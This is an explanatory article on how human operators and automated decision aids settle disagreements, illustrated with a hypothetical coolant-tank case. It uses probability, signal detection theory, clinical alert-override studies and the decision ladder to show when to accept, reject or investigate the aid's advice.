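# Resolving disagreement between a human operator and an automated decision aid

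## Operators, decision aids and conflicting plans

A decision aid is a system that recommends a diagnosis or a course of action and leaves the decision to a person. That person, the operator, supervises a process and is responsible for its outcome. Plant operators, pilots, air traffic controllers and clinicians are all operators in this sense. When the aid recommends a different course of action from the one the operator intends, the operator has to find out where the aid's reasoning differs from their own, and has to act even if they cannot do so in time.

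### Supervisory control

Engineers call the usual setting for such conflicts supervisory control. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, defined it as a situation in which a person interprets events with a computer's help and gives subgoals to a computer, which then pursues them automatically. The operator mostly doesn't control the process by hand, but plans, instructs the automation, watches it run, notices when it fails or finishes, and steps in when something goes wrong.

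Sheridan drew the arrangement as three connected parts: the operator, the controlled process and the decision aid. The operator sends commands to the process and gets measurements back, and also puts questions to the aid and gets answers or advice. The operator has a mental model of the process, meaning a working idea of its present state and of how it behaves. The aid contains a computer model of the same process, perhaps a set of equations, perhaps a list of if-then rules. The true state of the process is accessible to either of them only through measurement, and the two sets of measurements need not match. An operator may have heard from a maintenance crew about a repair that nobody entered in the computer, while the aid may receive a signal that appears on none of the operator's displays. (Sheridan allowed for a second human in the aid's place, and the diagram stays the same.)

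He also separated how definite a model is from whether it is right. "Knowledge", in his technical sense, is the drop in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, between having no expectation at all and having the expectation that the model now contains. Suppose a process can be in one of two states. One party gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the other party gives 20% and 80%. Each then has the same amount of knowledge, 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, and they point in opposite directions. For the gap between them Sheridan used the word calibration, and one of his measures of it (strictly of miscalibration, since it grows as the models diverge) is the relative entropy

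C = Σ q log₂(q/p)

where p stands for the probabilities in the model under examination and q for those in the reference. Here C comes to 1.2 bits. The reference can be the truth, but it can equally be the other party's model, in which case C measures disagreement and is silent about who is mistaken. If p is zero for a state to which q gives any weight, C is infinite. Sheridan thought this sensible, because no amount of evidence can shift a party who gave a hypothesis no chance to begin with.

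At a hypothetical plant, the coolant tank's level reading is falling. The operator suspects a leak and wants to shut the plant down, but the decision aid diagnoses a faulty level sensor and recommends keeping the plant running.

### What different aids do

How such a conflict arises depends on what the aid is designed to do. Some aids only inform. In the tank case, one might plot the level against time and leave the interpretation to the operator, who could dispute the plot but would have no rival plan to dispute. An aid that recommends would output "run on", with or without reasons. With a critiquing aid, the operator proposes a plan first and the aid comments only on the plan's significant faults, so it would respond to a request for a shutdown by pointing to the suspect sensor. Other systems act unless stopped, and one of these would keep the plant running unless the operator countermanded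 it. Strictly, such a system is no longer a decision aid, because the operator's silence counts as a decision.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance on which clinical programs count as medical devices, distinguishes software that informs or influences a clinician's decision from software meant to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. The first group includes a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat. It also includes some programs that critique a single order the clinician has already written, for instance by flagging low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin, or by pointing out that a test duplicates an earlier one. The FDA also considers urgency, because in its view a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation independently.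 Output that serves as advice in routine care may therefore be close to an instruction in an emergency.

The European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA (2026), distinguishes four levels of AI. Level 0 covers automated gathering and analysis of information with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems help a person acquire information, analyse it or decide. Level 2 systems take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 people intervene little or not at all in real time. An aid that recommends and an aid that critiques would both be at Level 1, but only a recommendation can reach operators before they have formed a view, because a critique needs the operator's plan as its input.

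### Why conflict is routine

An operator could simply follow an aid that was never wrong, and would have little use for one that always matched the operator's own conclusion. Real aids fall between these cases. Even a good operator and a good aid can disagree often. If each is right nine times in ten on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated, they will differ in 18 of every 100 cases.

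In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared an AI system's first recommendations with physicians' final ones in online urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai Connect. Adjudicators rated the two equal in quality in 67.9% of cases, the AI better in 20.8% and the physician better in 11.3%. The AI appeared stronger at spotting critical warning signs and following guidelines. The physicians were better at adapting to information that changed during the consultation, roughly as Sheridan's point about unequal measurements would suggest. However, the adjudicators could see which recommendation came from which source, and it is not known whether the physicians had looked at the AI's advice. Even so, always siding with one party would have discarded a fair number of better recommendations from the other. How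 likely each party is to be right when they disagree must be calculated separately, since it cannot be inferred from overall accuracy alone.

An operator can over-rely on the aid by accepting wrong advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting right advice. Deferring to the aid when the tank is leaking is over-reliance, while shutting down against its advice when the sensor is broken is under-reliance. The FDA uses the older term "automation bias" for people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and includes cases where a clinician does nothing because no prompt appeared. The opposite tendency has no equally settled name, though EASA lists "under-trust" beside "over-trust" among the hazards of AI in aviation.

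### The operator as filter

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods analyzed a hypothetical computer consultant to show what job a fallible adviser leaves to the person. Its designers aimed to make it "usually" correct and treated its users as secondary. The user starts a session, and the machine controls which data the user must supply, then offers a solution. The user may ask for an explanation, which is normally a justification of that solution, and finally accepts the solution or overrides it.

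The person in this arrangement gathers data for the machine and filters out its poor solutions. Woods remarked that designers were using the human as an interface between the machine and its environment, instead of building an interface between the machine and its user. When users declined to follow the machine's advice, designers tended to see a problem of "user acceptance" and try to solve it with conveniences such as automatic report forms. Woods thought the refusals were very often caused by the design itself.

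His best-known point concerns authority. The operator is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its advice. Woods saw in this the danger of a double bind. Some operators will reject everything, finding or creating grounds for calling the machine unreliable. Others will stop deciding, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them, whatever the circumstances. In the tank case, an operator who shuts down against advice and then finds a broken sensor has to account for both the lost production and the ignored advice. An operator who follows advice to keep running and then has a leak can at least point to the recommendation. Someone who refers a problem to a human specialist generally passes on authority and responsibility together. With a computer consultant, the operator gives up much of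 the practical authority but remains responsible.

Woods suggested using signal detection theory to describe how operators filter a machine's advice. The theory separates sensitivity, which is the ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, from the response criterion, which is the amount of evidence a person needs before accepting a solution. Telling operators to be more sceptical shifts the criterion, so they accept less bad advice but also less good advice. Only greater sensitivity reduces over-reliance and under-reliance together. Woods reported that very little was known about what makes people sensitive in this way, or how much expertise they need to recognise a case beyond the machine's abilities.

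Woods had doubts about the obvious remedy, in which operators work out their own answer first and then compare it with the machine's. Two complete solutions to the same problem provide redundancy, but the person and the machine might instead have contributed different kinds of competence. The operator must still choose between the two answers, so the double bind remains. The method also depends on a skill that may fade if the machine does most of the diagnosing. Woods quoted a description of engineers whose circuit layout program finishes all but five wires. They do not know why the program placed the other parts as it did, and have to rethink the whole problem from the beginning.

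Woods left readers to judge how closely real systems resembled his hypothetical one. He cited earlier observations of the double bind in simpler decision aids and in automated control, including a study of a steel mill, but gave no figures for how often it occurs. His paper is good evidence that the design he describes is likely to cause trouble, but gives little indication of how much. The bind also depends on accepting and rejecting being the only practical options, which a designer can change.

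Woods proposed that the operator treat the machine's output as evidence or testimony, to be weighed with everything else. He drew on mathematical models of an automated monitor followed by a human decision-maker, in which the pair can do better or worse than the monitor alone. Even a sensitive monitor's evidence loses value rapidly if the monitor is biased for or against some event. He also drew on studies of a university computing service, where consultations were unsatisfactory when the adviser controlled them. The adviser asked for particular facts, thought it over and gave a solution, often to the wrong problem. In the successful sessions, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. In the tank example, this approach would make "run on" the start of an inquiry into what makes the sensor suspect. Critiquing programs were one of the designs Woods recommended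 for this purpose.

### Old aids and new ones

Research on these conflicts comes mainly from process control (especially nuclear power), aviation and medicine. In newer experiments, people receive advice from AI models. The early research concerns expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules obtained from a human specialist. *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), the International Atomic Energy Agency's report of a 1988 meeting, surveyed those built or planned for nuclear plants. All of them advised a human user, except for a few rule-based controllers that ran a process directly. The participants considered it out of the question for such a system to have a role superior to a human's.

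An expert system is convenient in a dispute because someone can list the rules that led to its conclusion, and the operator can look for the one that is wrong. Vendors did not always provide these listings, although they existed. Woods had heard developers worry that a series of them would help competitors build a comparable product.

A learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on data, has no such list. EASA notes that the performance of these systems depends heavily on their training and operational data, that developers may find it hard to specify their behaviour fully in requirements, and that they can be sensitive to a change of operating context or a model update. When an operator disagrees with a learned model, the model may have the better diagnosis, or the case may be unlike anything in its training data, and the output can look the same either way. With a language model,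 an operator can also describe a plan in ordinary words, ask why the model recommends something else, and get an answer at once, which the old consultants mostly did not allow. However, the answer is generated text, and the reasons in it may not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

Sheridan's two models and Woods's accept-or-reject bind do not depend on how the aid works internally, so they apply fairly directly to learned systems. Early results about explanations carry over less well, because in the 1980s an explanation was usually a record of the rules the program had used.

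## Accept, reject or investigate: what the probabilities say

Suppose that the decision aid at the coolant tank is right in 70% of cases and the operator, working alone, is right in 60%. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) uses a short probability calculation to argue that considering the aid's advice can still be worse than having no aid.

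### When discretion lowers accuracy

In their example, the user reads the advice, thinks about it and accepts half of it, with no ability to tell the right advice from the wrong. Thinking takes time. After a rejection the user has to solve the problem in whatever time remains, and Lehner and colleagues supposed that the user's accuracy then drops to 40%. The pair is right with probability

.5 × .7 + .5 × .4 = .55

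which is worse than either party alone. More generally, a user who accepts a share s of the advice at random is right with probability .4 + .3s. They have to accept two-thirds of it just to get back to 60%, and they do best by accepting all of it.

The 40% figure is a fairly harsh assumption, but random discretion doesn't help even without it. If rejecting advice didn't reduce accuracy, the user would be right between 60% and 70% of the time, still no better than someone who always followed the aid. On this arithmetic, anyone who can't tell good advice from bad does best by adopting one of the two habits in Woods's double bind, either rejecting everything or accepting everything.

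The result changes once the user has some discrimination. Let r be the probability that the advice is right, h the share of right advice that the user accepts, and f the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. Let u₁ be the user's accuracy after rejecting right advice, and u₀ their accuracy after rejecting wrong advice. Then

P(correct) = rh + r(1 − h)u₁ + (1 − r)(1 − f)u₀

If the user accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, and everything else stays the same, the pair is right .49 + .084 + .084, or about 66%, of the time. A little of the improvement comes from accepting more advice overall (58% instead of half), but most of it comes from telling right advice from wrong, since accepting 58% at random would have given 57%. The pair now does better than the unaided user but still worse than the aid alone (70%). To beat the aid, the user would have to accept about 78% of right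 advice and reject about 78% of wrong advice.

A user who is very good at telling right advice from wrong can benefit even from an aid that is less accurate than they are. If the aid is right only 55% of the time, a user who accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice reaches 68% accuracy. Knowing one's own limits also helps. Lehner and colleagues considered a user who can predict, 70% of the time, whether they would solve a problem correctly, and who consults the original aid, which is right 70% of the time, only when they expect to fail. That user reaches 74% accuracy if deciding whether to consult the aid takes no time.

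Lehner and colleagues expected readers to object that people surely accept good advice more often than bad. They replied that nobody should assume this, because it means assuming that the less accurate problem-solver can catch the more accurate one's errors before doing any independent work. This seems too strong. An operator who has just seen water on the floor under the tank can catch one particular error without being the better diagnostician in general. But it is reasonable to ask for evidence that users can tell good advice from bad. To help users do this, Lehner and colleagues suggested that designers teach them roughly how the aid works, or have the aid flag cases where data are missing or where a small change in the inputs would reverse the recommendation.

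Lehner and colleagues also asked what happens if the user and the aid tend to fail on the same problems, as they might when designers build an aid to imitate a human expert. In their extreme case, the aid solves every problem that the user would solve, and some others. A user who rejects right advice is then right with probability .6/.7, and a user who rejects wrong advice is never right. With the 70% and 30% acceptance rates, the pair is right 67% of the time, compared with 68% when their errors are independent. Lehner and colleagues called this effect small.

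However, that 68% comes from the example with the 55% aid and the very discriminating user. The matching example gave 66%, but that isn't a fair comparison either, because it assumes 40% accuracy after a rejection while the correlated version assumes an unaided accuracy of 60%. With 60% in both versions, independent errors give .49 + .126 + .126, or about 74%, against 67% for correlated ones. Correlated errors therefore lower accuracy by about seven points instead of one. Lehner and colleagues doubted that aids should mimic human experts, and the corrected figures support that doubt more strongly than the original ones did.

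### Who is right once the two disagree

In these examples, the user judges the advice before forming their own answer. An operator who already wants to shut down also knows that the aid disagrees.

Take a question with two possible answers, such as leak or faulty sensor, and assume that the errors are independent. The aid is right and the operator wrong with probability .7 × .4 = .28. The operator is right and the aid wrong with probability .6 × .3 = .18. They disagree in 46% of cases, and when they do, the aid is right with probability

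.28 / (.28 + .18) ≈ .61

Dividing the aid's odds of being right (7 to 3) by the operator's (3 to 2) gives the same answer, odds of about 1.56 to 1 in the aid's favour. Odds make the comparison easier when both parties are very accurate. If the operator is right 95% of the time and the aid 99%, they rarely disagree, but when they do, the aid is right about 84% of the time. When two equally accurate parties disagree, each is right half the time, however accurate they are.

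Correlated errors make disagreements rarer and more one-sided. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the probability that both parties are wrong as

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. A positive ρ moves cases out of disagreement and into shared success or shared failure. It takes the same amount from the aid's wins as from the operator's, so the party that had fewer loses a larger proportion of them.

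*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a realistic value of ρ. AI models and committees of three human raters answered 3,957 questions about AI safety tasks, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan, and the correlation between human and model errors was .41. If the human is right 60% of the time and the aid 70%, that correlation raises the aid's chance of being right in a disagreement to 68%, from 61% with uncorrelated errors.

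There are often more than two possible answers, so both parties can be wrong and still disagree. This would happen if the tank's level were falling because someone had left a drain valve open. No simple formula covers this case because, as *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) points out, one would have to know how often both parties make the same mistake. The table shows the extreme case where they never do.

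| Operator right 60%, aid right 70% | Only the aid right | Only the operator right | Both wrong, different answers | Aid right, given disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, independent errors | .28 | .18 | none | .61 |
| Two answers, error correlation .41 | .19 | .09 | none | .68 |
| Two answers, aid right whenever the operator is | .10 | 0 | none | 1.00 |
| Many answers, independent errors that never match | .28 | .18 | .12 | .48 |

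In the last row the aid is still the better bet of the two, but it is more likely wrong than right.

Real figures are close to the simple calculation. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so it was right in about 62% of the disagreements. The two sides were more evenly matched in the study by Shi and colleagues, where only the humans were right on 12.7% of questions and only Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 15.5%.

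On two-answer questions, the party with the better overall record is more likely to be right in an average disagreement, regardless of the correlation, because the difference between the first two columns of the table equals the difference in overall accuracy. An operator with the weaker record therefore needs a reason to think a case isn't average before favoring their own answer.

When a question has only two possible answers, overriding the aid means choosing the opposite answer, so overrides improve on the aid overall only if it was wrong in more than half of the cases the operator overrode. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derived conditions under which a human and a machine together outperform either alone. These conditions also depend on whether each can identify and correct the other's errors. They use the psychologist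 Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for the relatively uncommon cases in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's mistake. In seven clinical case studies, they also saw what they call a dominance trap, in which people become less willing to correct a much stronger algorithm.

### Filtering as signal detection

How well do people pick out those cases? The signal-detection model from Woods's discussion can put numbers on it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of right and wrong advice in the operator's eyes, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the cut-off for acceptance, with zero for a neutral operator and positive values for one who tends to reject. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve,

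d′ = z(h) − z(f)  and  c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

The moderately discriminating user in Lehner's example accepts 70% of correct advice and 30% of incorrect advice, which gives a d′ of 1.05 and a neutral criterion. The people in Berger's datasets were much worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and in 20% of those where it was wrong. Those pooled rates imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion (c) of about 0.63, which indicates a marked tendency to reject.

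People were right in about 52% of disagreements, but always deferring to the AI would have made them right in 62%. Moving their cut-off for accepting the AI's answer would have recovered most of this loss but gained little more, because with a d′ of 0.43 even the best possible cut-off yields about 63%. These figures are averages, and results differed greatly between datasets. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of people telling right answers from wrong ones better when the AI explained its answers.

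*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also found that people give advice too little weight. It analysed an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The paper estimates that giving it the right weight would have added about 2.6 points with the stronger model, GPT-4o, and almost nothing with the weaker one.

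More trust isn't always better, though. Kong and colleagues show mathematically that someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent counts the shared part twice, and that a more capable AI can then make the human-AI pair less accurate. If the operator and the aid have both read the same faulty gauge, their two opinions rest on a single reading. Some distrust of the aid partly offsets the double counting.

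An aid can raise its user's sensitivity by being less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with 110 participants and an AI that was right 66% of the time. The experiment varied how well the AI's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. After seeing the advice, participants were right 67% of the time when the confidence carried no information and 78% of the time when it separated the answers almost perfectly.

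An aid that raises alarms has its own criterion for raising them. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automated monitor and the person who checks its alarms as two noisy, partly correlated detectors. Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that works best for the monitor alone, but Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold isn't the best for the pair, because the pair's performance also depends on the operator's workload and way of monitoring.

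The operator should adjust their criterion to the aid's diagnosis in each case. If the aid blames the sensor, for example, the operator should require stronger evidence of a leak than before. Robinson and Sorkin described this kind of criterion in 1985 as a contingent cutoff. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that operators adjust in the right direction, but by less than they should.

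The choice also depends on the cost of each error. The aid is 61% likely to be right about the sensor, but shutting down is still the better choice if an ignored leak would cost more than about 1.6 times as much as a needless shutdown. Rejecting advice that is probably right can be sensible, even though it will be scored as an error if only right and wrong answers are counted.

### What an investigation is worth

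The operator may also be able to delay the choice and look for more evidence. Suppose someone can inspect the floor under the tank, and the inspection is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a leak. An operator who acts on the result will be right in 90% of disagreements, compared with 61% for following the aid. Across all cases, including those where the operator and the aid agree, accuracy rises from 70% to about 83%.

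A weak check can be useless. If the inspection were right only 60% of the time and pointed to a leak, the aid would still be slightly more likely to be right, at 51%. The operator would do the same thing whatever the inspection showed, so there would be no reason to wait for it. Rereading the suspect sensor is also useless, because the operator and the aid have already used that evidence. Lehner's user likewise delays the decision by considering the advice but learns nothing new.

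The operator should weigh the gain from checking against the harm from waiting. If every wrong decision does the same harm, the good check is worth making as long as the delay does less than 29% of that harm. At the tank, a few minutes matter little if the sensor is broken, but a leak would keep draining coolant. The operator should therefore multiply the damage from those extra minutes by the probability of a leak, here 39%. A hard deadline may leave no time to check.

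Asking a second person is another way to investigate. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. The procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice directly, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. But the tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong, so they were right about 62% of the time. That is no better on average than always siding with the AI, which suggests the second opinion mostly made up for the first person's reluctance to change their mind.

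People can easily lose their independence when they see a model's answers before judging for themselves. Shi and colleagues compared unassisted committees with committees whose members first saw three candidate answers from a model. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the unassisted committees were right 36.7% of the time and the assisted ones 20.6%. The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole difference.

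### Clinicians and overridden alerts

Hospitals have the largest record of people overriding a decision aid's advice. When a clinician enters a prescription, the ordering system may show an alert about an allergy, a dose or an interaction with another drug. Each alert is a disagreement because it critiques a decision the clinician has already made. The clinician can then change the order or override the alert.

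How often clinicians follow an alert varies widely with the type of alert. At a specialty hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The hospital used more forceful alerts for problems it considered more serious, so the differences reflect both the forcefulness of the alert and the seriousness of the problem.

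An override can also be a decision to investigate, although a bare override rate counts it as a rejection. Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, followed 154 patients in Geneva whose doctors had overridden an alert about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Within a week, 92% of those on the geriatric ward and 81% of those on the orthopaedic ward had an electrocardiogram, the test that would reveal the problem. Doctors changed the treatment of only three patients, all after the test showed a prolonged QT interval. It is unclear how many of the tests were a response to the alert, since only five records gave this risk as the reason. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 60% of alerts about high blood pressure, and in more than a third of those overrides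 they gave the reason that they would repeat the measurement.

Other overrides look like habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from one American hospital in 2023 and found that clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Many of these overrides were probably justified. Only about 10% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the others concerned a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before.

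But clinicians also overrode 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, which suggests that the alert's content made almost no difference. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expected these alerts and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss them. No reviewers judged whether individual overrides were right.

Clinicians override rarer and more specific alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these warnings. The rate was 4% in emergency care, 57% in rheumatology, and 60% where the patient had already taken such a drug. Clinicians seem to have given a good deal of weight to past tolerance, which is information about the particular patient.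 Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that was meant for hospital admissions but fired when an outpatient provider opened the patient's record.

The main source on whether clinicians were right to override alerts is an older review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), which covers 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. In these studies, reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, drew up criteria from guidelines and published data, then checked the prescriber's stated reason against the patient's chart. They judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Their agreement was high (a kappa of .79 to .97, where 1 is perfect), which shows that they applied the criteria consistently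 but not that the criteria were correct. In all five studies that looked at harm to patients, inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug effects.

Reviewers' verdicts on overrides differ far more between types of alert than the override rates do. In one outpatient study in the review, clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers approved 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney ones. Overriding beats compliance if the aid is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, so by this test clinicians were right to favor overriding for allergy alerts but not for kidney alerts. These reviews don't cover alerts that clinicians wrongly obeyed, so they can't supply the acceptance rates needed to calculate d′.

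*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) gives some idea of when overriding a kidney alert is appropriate. Reviewers approved 85 of 289 overrides, most of them for patients whose kidney function had fallen only temporarily below the drug's threshold. The 40 prescribers who saw more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others averaged 70%.

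## Finding the last point on which the two agree

In the coolant tank disagreement, arguing about the plans themselves settles little, because shutting down is sensible if the tank is leaking and continuing to run is sensible if the sensor is broken. Each plan follows from a chain of conclusions, and the operator's chain and the aid's usually begin the same way. An operator who finds the first conclusion on which they differ can avoid examining most of either chain.

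### The decision ladder

The standard chart of such a chain is the decision ladder, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1970s. Naikar (2010) describes the ladder's parts in *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model*. Boxes stand for activities, such as observing or planning, and ovals stand for the states of knowledge that result from them.

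On the left leg, which goes up, the decision-maker works out what is happening. An activation, such as an alarm, produces an alert, which means the decision-maker knows only that something needs attention. Observing then produces information (readings, reports, things seen on a walk round the plant), and identifying turns that information into a system state, or diagnosis. At the top, the decision-maker predicts where that state could lead, weighs the options against the goals, perhaps several times, and chooses one goal and a target state for the plant. On the right leg, which goes down, the decision-maker chooses tasks and resources, plans a procedure and carries it out.

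Rasmussen based the ladder on recordings of experienced power-station workers thinking aloud. According to Naikar, the workers mostly made statements or asked questions about what they knew of the plant, their tasks and their actions. They revealed very little about how they processed information, though they revealed more when the task was unfamiliar. Statements about what someone knows help in a dispute because an operator who can't describe how they recognised a leak can still report that they think there is one.

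Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, used the ladder to plan the automation of a US Navy missile that controllers can redirect in flight. In their view, the same states of knowledge have to be covered whether a person or a computer decides. The operator's conclusions and the aid's therefore fit on one chart, even if the two reached them in different orders. Sheridan noted that an expert system may reason forward from data or back from a goal, so it is safer to sort an aid's conclusions by stage than by the order in which its program produced them.

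### Results that both can check

In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) treated the states of knowledge as "key nodes" for cooperation, where one partner can hand over an intermediate result for another to check or continue from. The three partners were the operators, the computer, and the plant's designers, whose decisions are built into the automation and the operators' training.

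Rasmussen and Goodstein started from the usual alternative, in which designers analyse a set of possible accidents in advance and write instructions for each, labelled by event, such as a small or large loss of coolant. During an accident, the operators diagnose the event and look up the instructions. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought it unreliable to treat such instructions as orders, since real events vary more than the categories do and the necessary equipment may be out for maintenance. Some designers wanted to store the diagnosis in advance as well. Rasmussen and Goodstein warned that this risked trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare ones.

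They wanted the computer to analyse the plant's actual measurements instead. It would check whether the sensor data were consistent, compare them with the known behaviour of components, and track mass and energy. It would then display the result at each key node, without recommending anything, so that operators could check it against their own judgement. At the tank, such a program would compare the measured flows in and out with the change in level. If the flows were equal and the level reading still fell, either water was leaving by an unmeasured route or the reading was wrong. The display couldn't show which was true, but the operator would see the disputed question before anyone had proposed a plan.

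On the right leg, an aid that disagrees with the operator over a goal or a procedure has to give the reason for its choice as well as the choice. Operators generally receive plenty of information about how equipment works but little about why the designers chose it. The reasons often stay in a company's habits or in the memory of a designer who has since changed jobs. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought this gap could be crucial when an operator considers overruling an interlock, a device that blocks an action under unsafe conditions.

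Rasmussen and Goodstein argued for this design but reported no trial of it. They conceded that the operator would have less data to integrate but would have to find the right display or ask the right question. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) similarly recommends that current systems show how present inputs become outputs, to help users reconcile an unexpected output with their own view.

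### The procedure

A consensus point is a stage of the reasoning at which the operator's and the aid's conclusions match. The point of divergence is the first stage after the last consensus point, where their conclusions differ. To find it, the operator states both conclusions at each stage, marks the last stage where they match, and names the next activity on the ladder. At first, the operator needs to examine only that activity.

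| State of knowledge | Operator | Decision aid | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The tank needs attention | The tank needs attention | Yes |
| Information | The level reading is falling | The level reading is falling | Yes |
| System state | The tank is leaking | The level sensor is faulty | No |
| Options | Shut down, or risk losing coolant | Run on, or lose production needlessly | No |
| Chosen goal | Protect the plant | Maintain production | No |
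| Target state | Shut down | Full power | No |
| Tasks and resources | Shutdown crew, backup cooling | Technician, replacement sensor | No |
| Procedure | Shutdown procedure | Sensor replacement during operation | No |

The operator and the aid differ in six rows of the table, but the last point on which they agree is the information. They diverge at the next step, identifying the state, where they drew different diagnoses from the same reading. Arguing about the value of lost production would therefore be premature, although the table makes it look as if they have different priorities.

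Two hypothetical questions test whether the lower rows depend on the diagnosis. Would the operator continue operating if the sensor were known to be faulty? Would the aid recommend a shutdown if someone entered a confirmed leak? If both answers are yes, the two will agree on the plan once they agree on the diagnosis. The second question is easy to test if the aid accepts a diagnosis as an input, but may be impossible to test otherwise.

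A consensus point is also easy to mark too far down. If the operator has seen water under the tank and the aid has no record of it, their information differs even though they agree on the level reading, so the point of divergence moves up to that row. Each party's list should therefore include everything it used.

The operator and the aid can also use the same word for different ranges. Sheridan described an experiment in which five people learned to diagnose faults in a simple circuit and wrote rules for doing so. One sorted the readings into "low" and "high", while another also used "medium". Similarly, a level the operator calls "low" may be within the aid's normal range. They can avoid this confusion by exchanging the number instead of the word.

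The operator and the aid may also agree but use different words. In *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, Rasmussen and Lind found from event reports and control-room studies that operators reason at different levels of abstraction, from a plant's purpose, through its functions, down to physical details. Suppose the operator's diagnosis is "we are losing coolant" and the aid's is "drain valve open". The operator has described a function and the aid a component, so they may both be right. They should restate the diagnoses at the same level before comparing them.

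The operator and the aid can agree on something false, as when both rely on the same faulty gauge. The procedure will not detect this error, so a reading that everything else depends on is worth checking separately.

### Which end to start from

The operator doesn't have to fill in the whole table. Naikar points out that experienced workers enter the ladder at different places and can move along it from right to left, and someone looking for a divergence can do the same.

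Working forward from the data finds the earliest difference. In the tank example, this means comparing the alert, then the information, then the system state. However, comparing the information may take a long time in a control room with hundreds of readings, and the effort is wasted if the operator and the aid share a diagnosis and differ only over a valve sequence.

Working back from the plans starts with the visible conflict. It is quick when the operator and the aid have the same goal but differ on how to reach it. Sheridan expected something similar from operators reviewing a computer-planned path, who might notice that the computer had left out a constraint they had assumed it would apply. At the tank, though, a backward search takes six comparisons to reach the shared information.

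A backward search can also stop too early. For example, the operator may attribute a falling level to a leaking pump seal, while the aid's diagnosis is an open drain valve. Both plans aim to stop the loss while the plant keeps running, so the goal and target state match, but the plans involve closing different valves. Someone working backward would reach the shared target state and wrongly conclude that the dispute was about tasks, when the tasks differ because the diagnoses do. The search can therefore safely stop at a matching goal only if the diagnoses behind it also match, or if the difference between them doesn't affect the choice of tasks.

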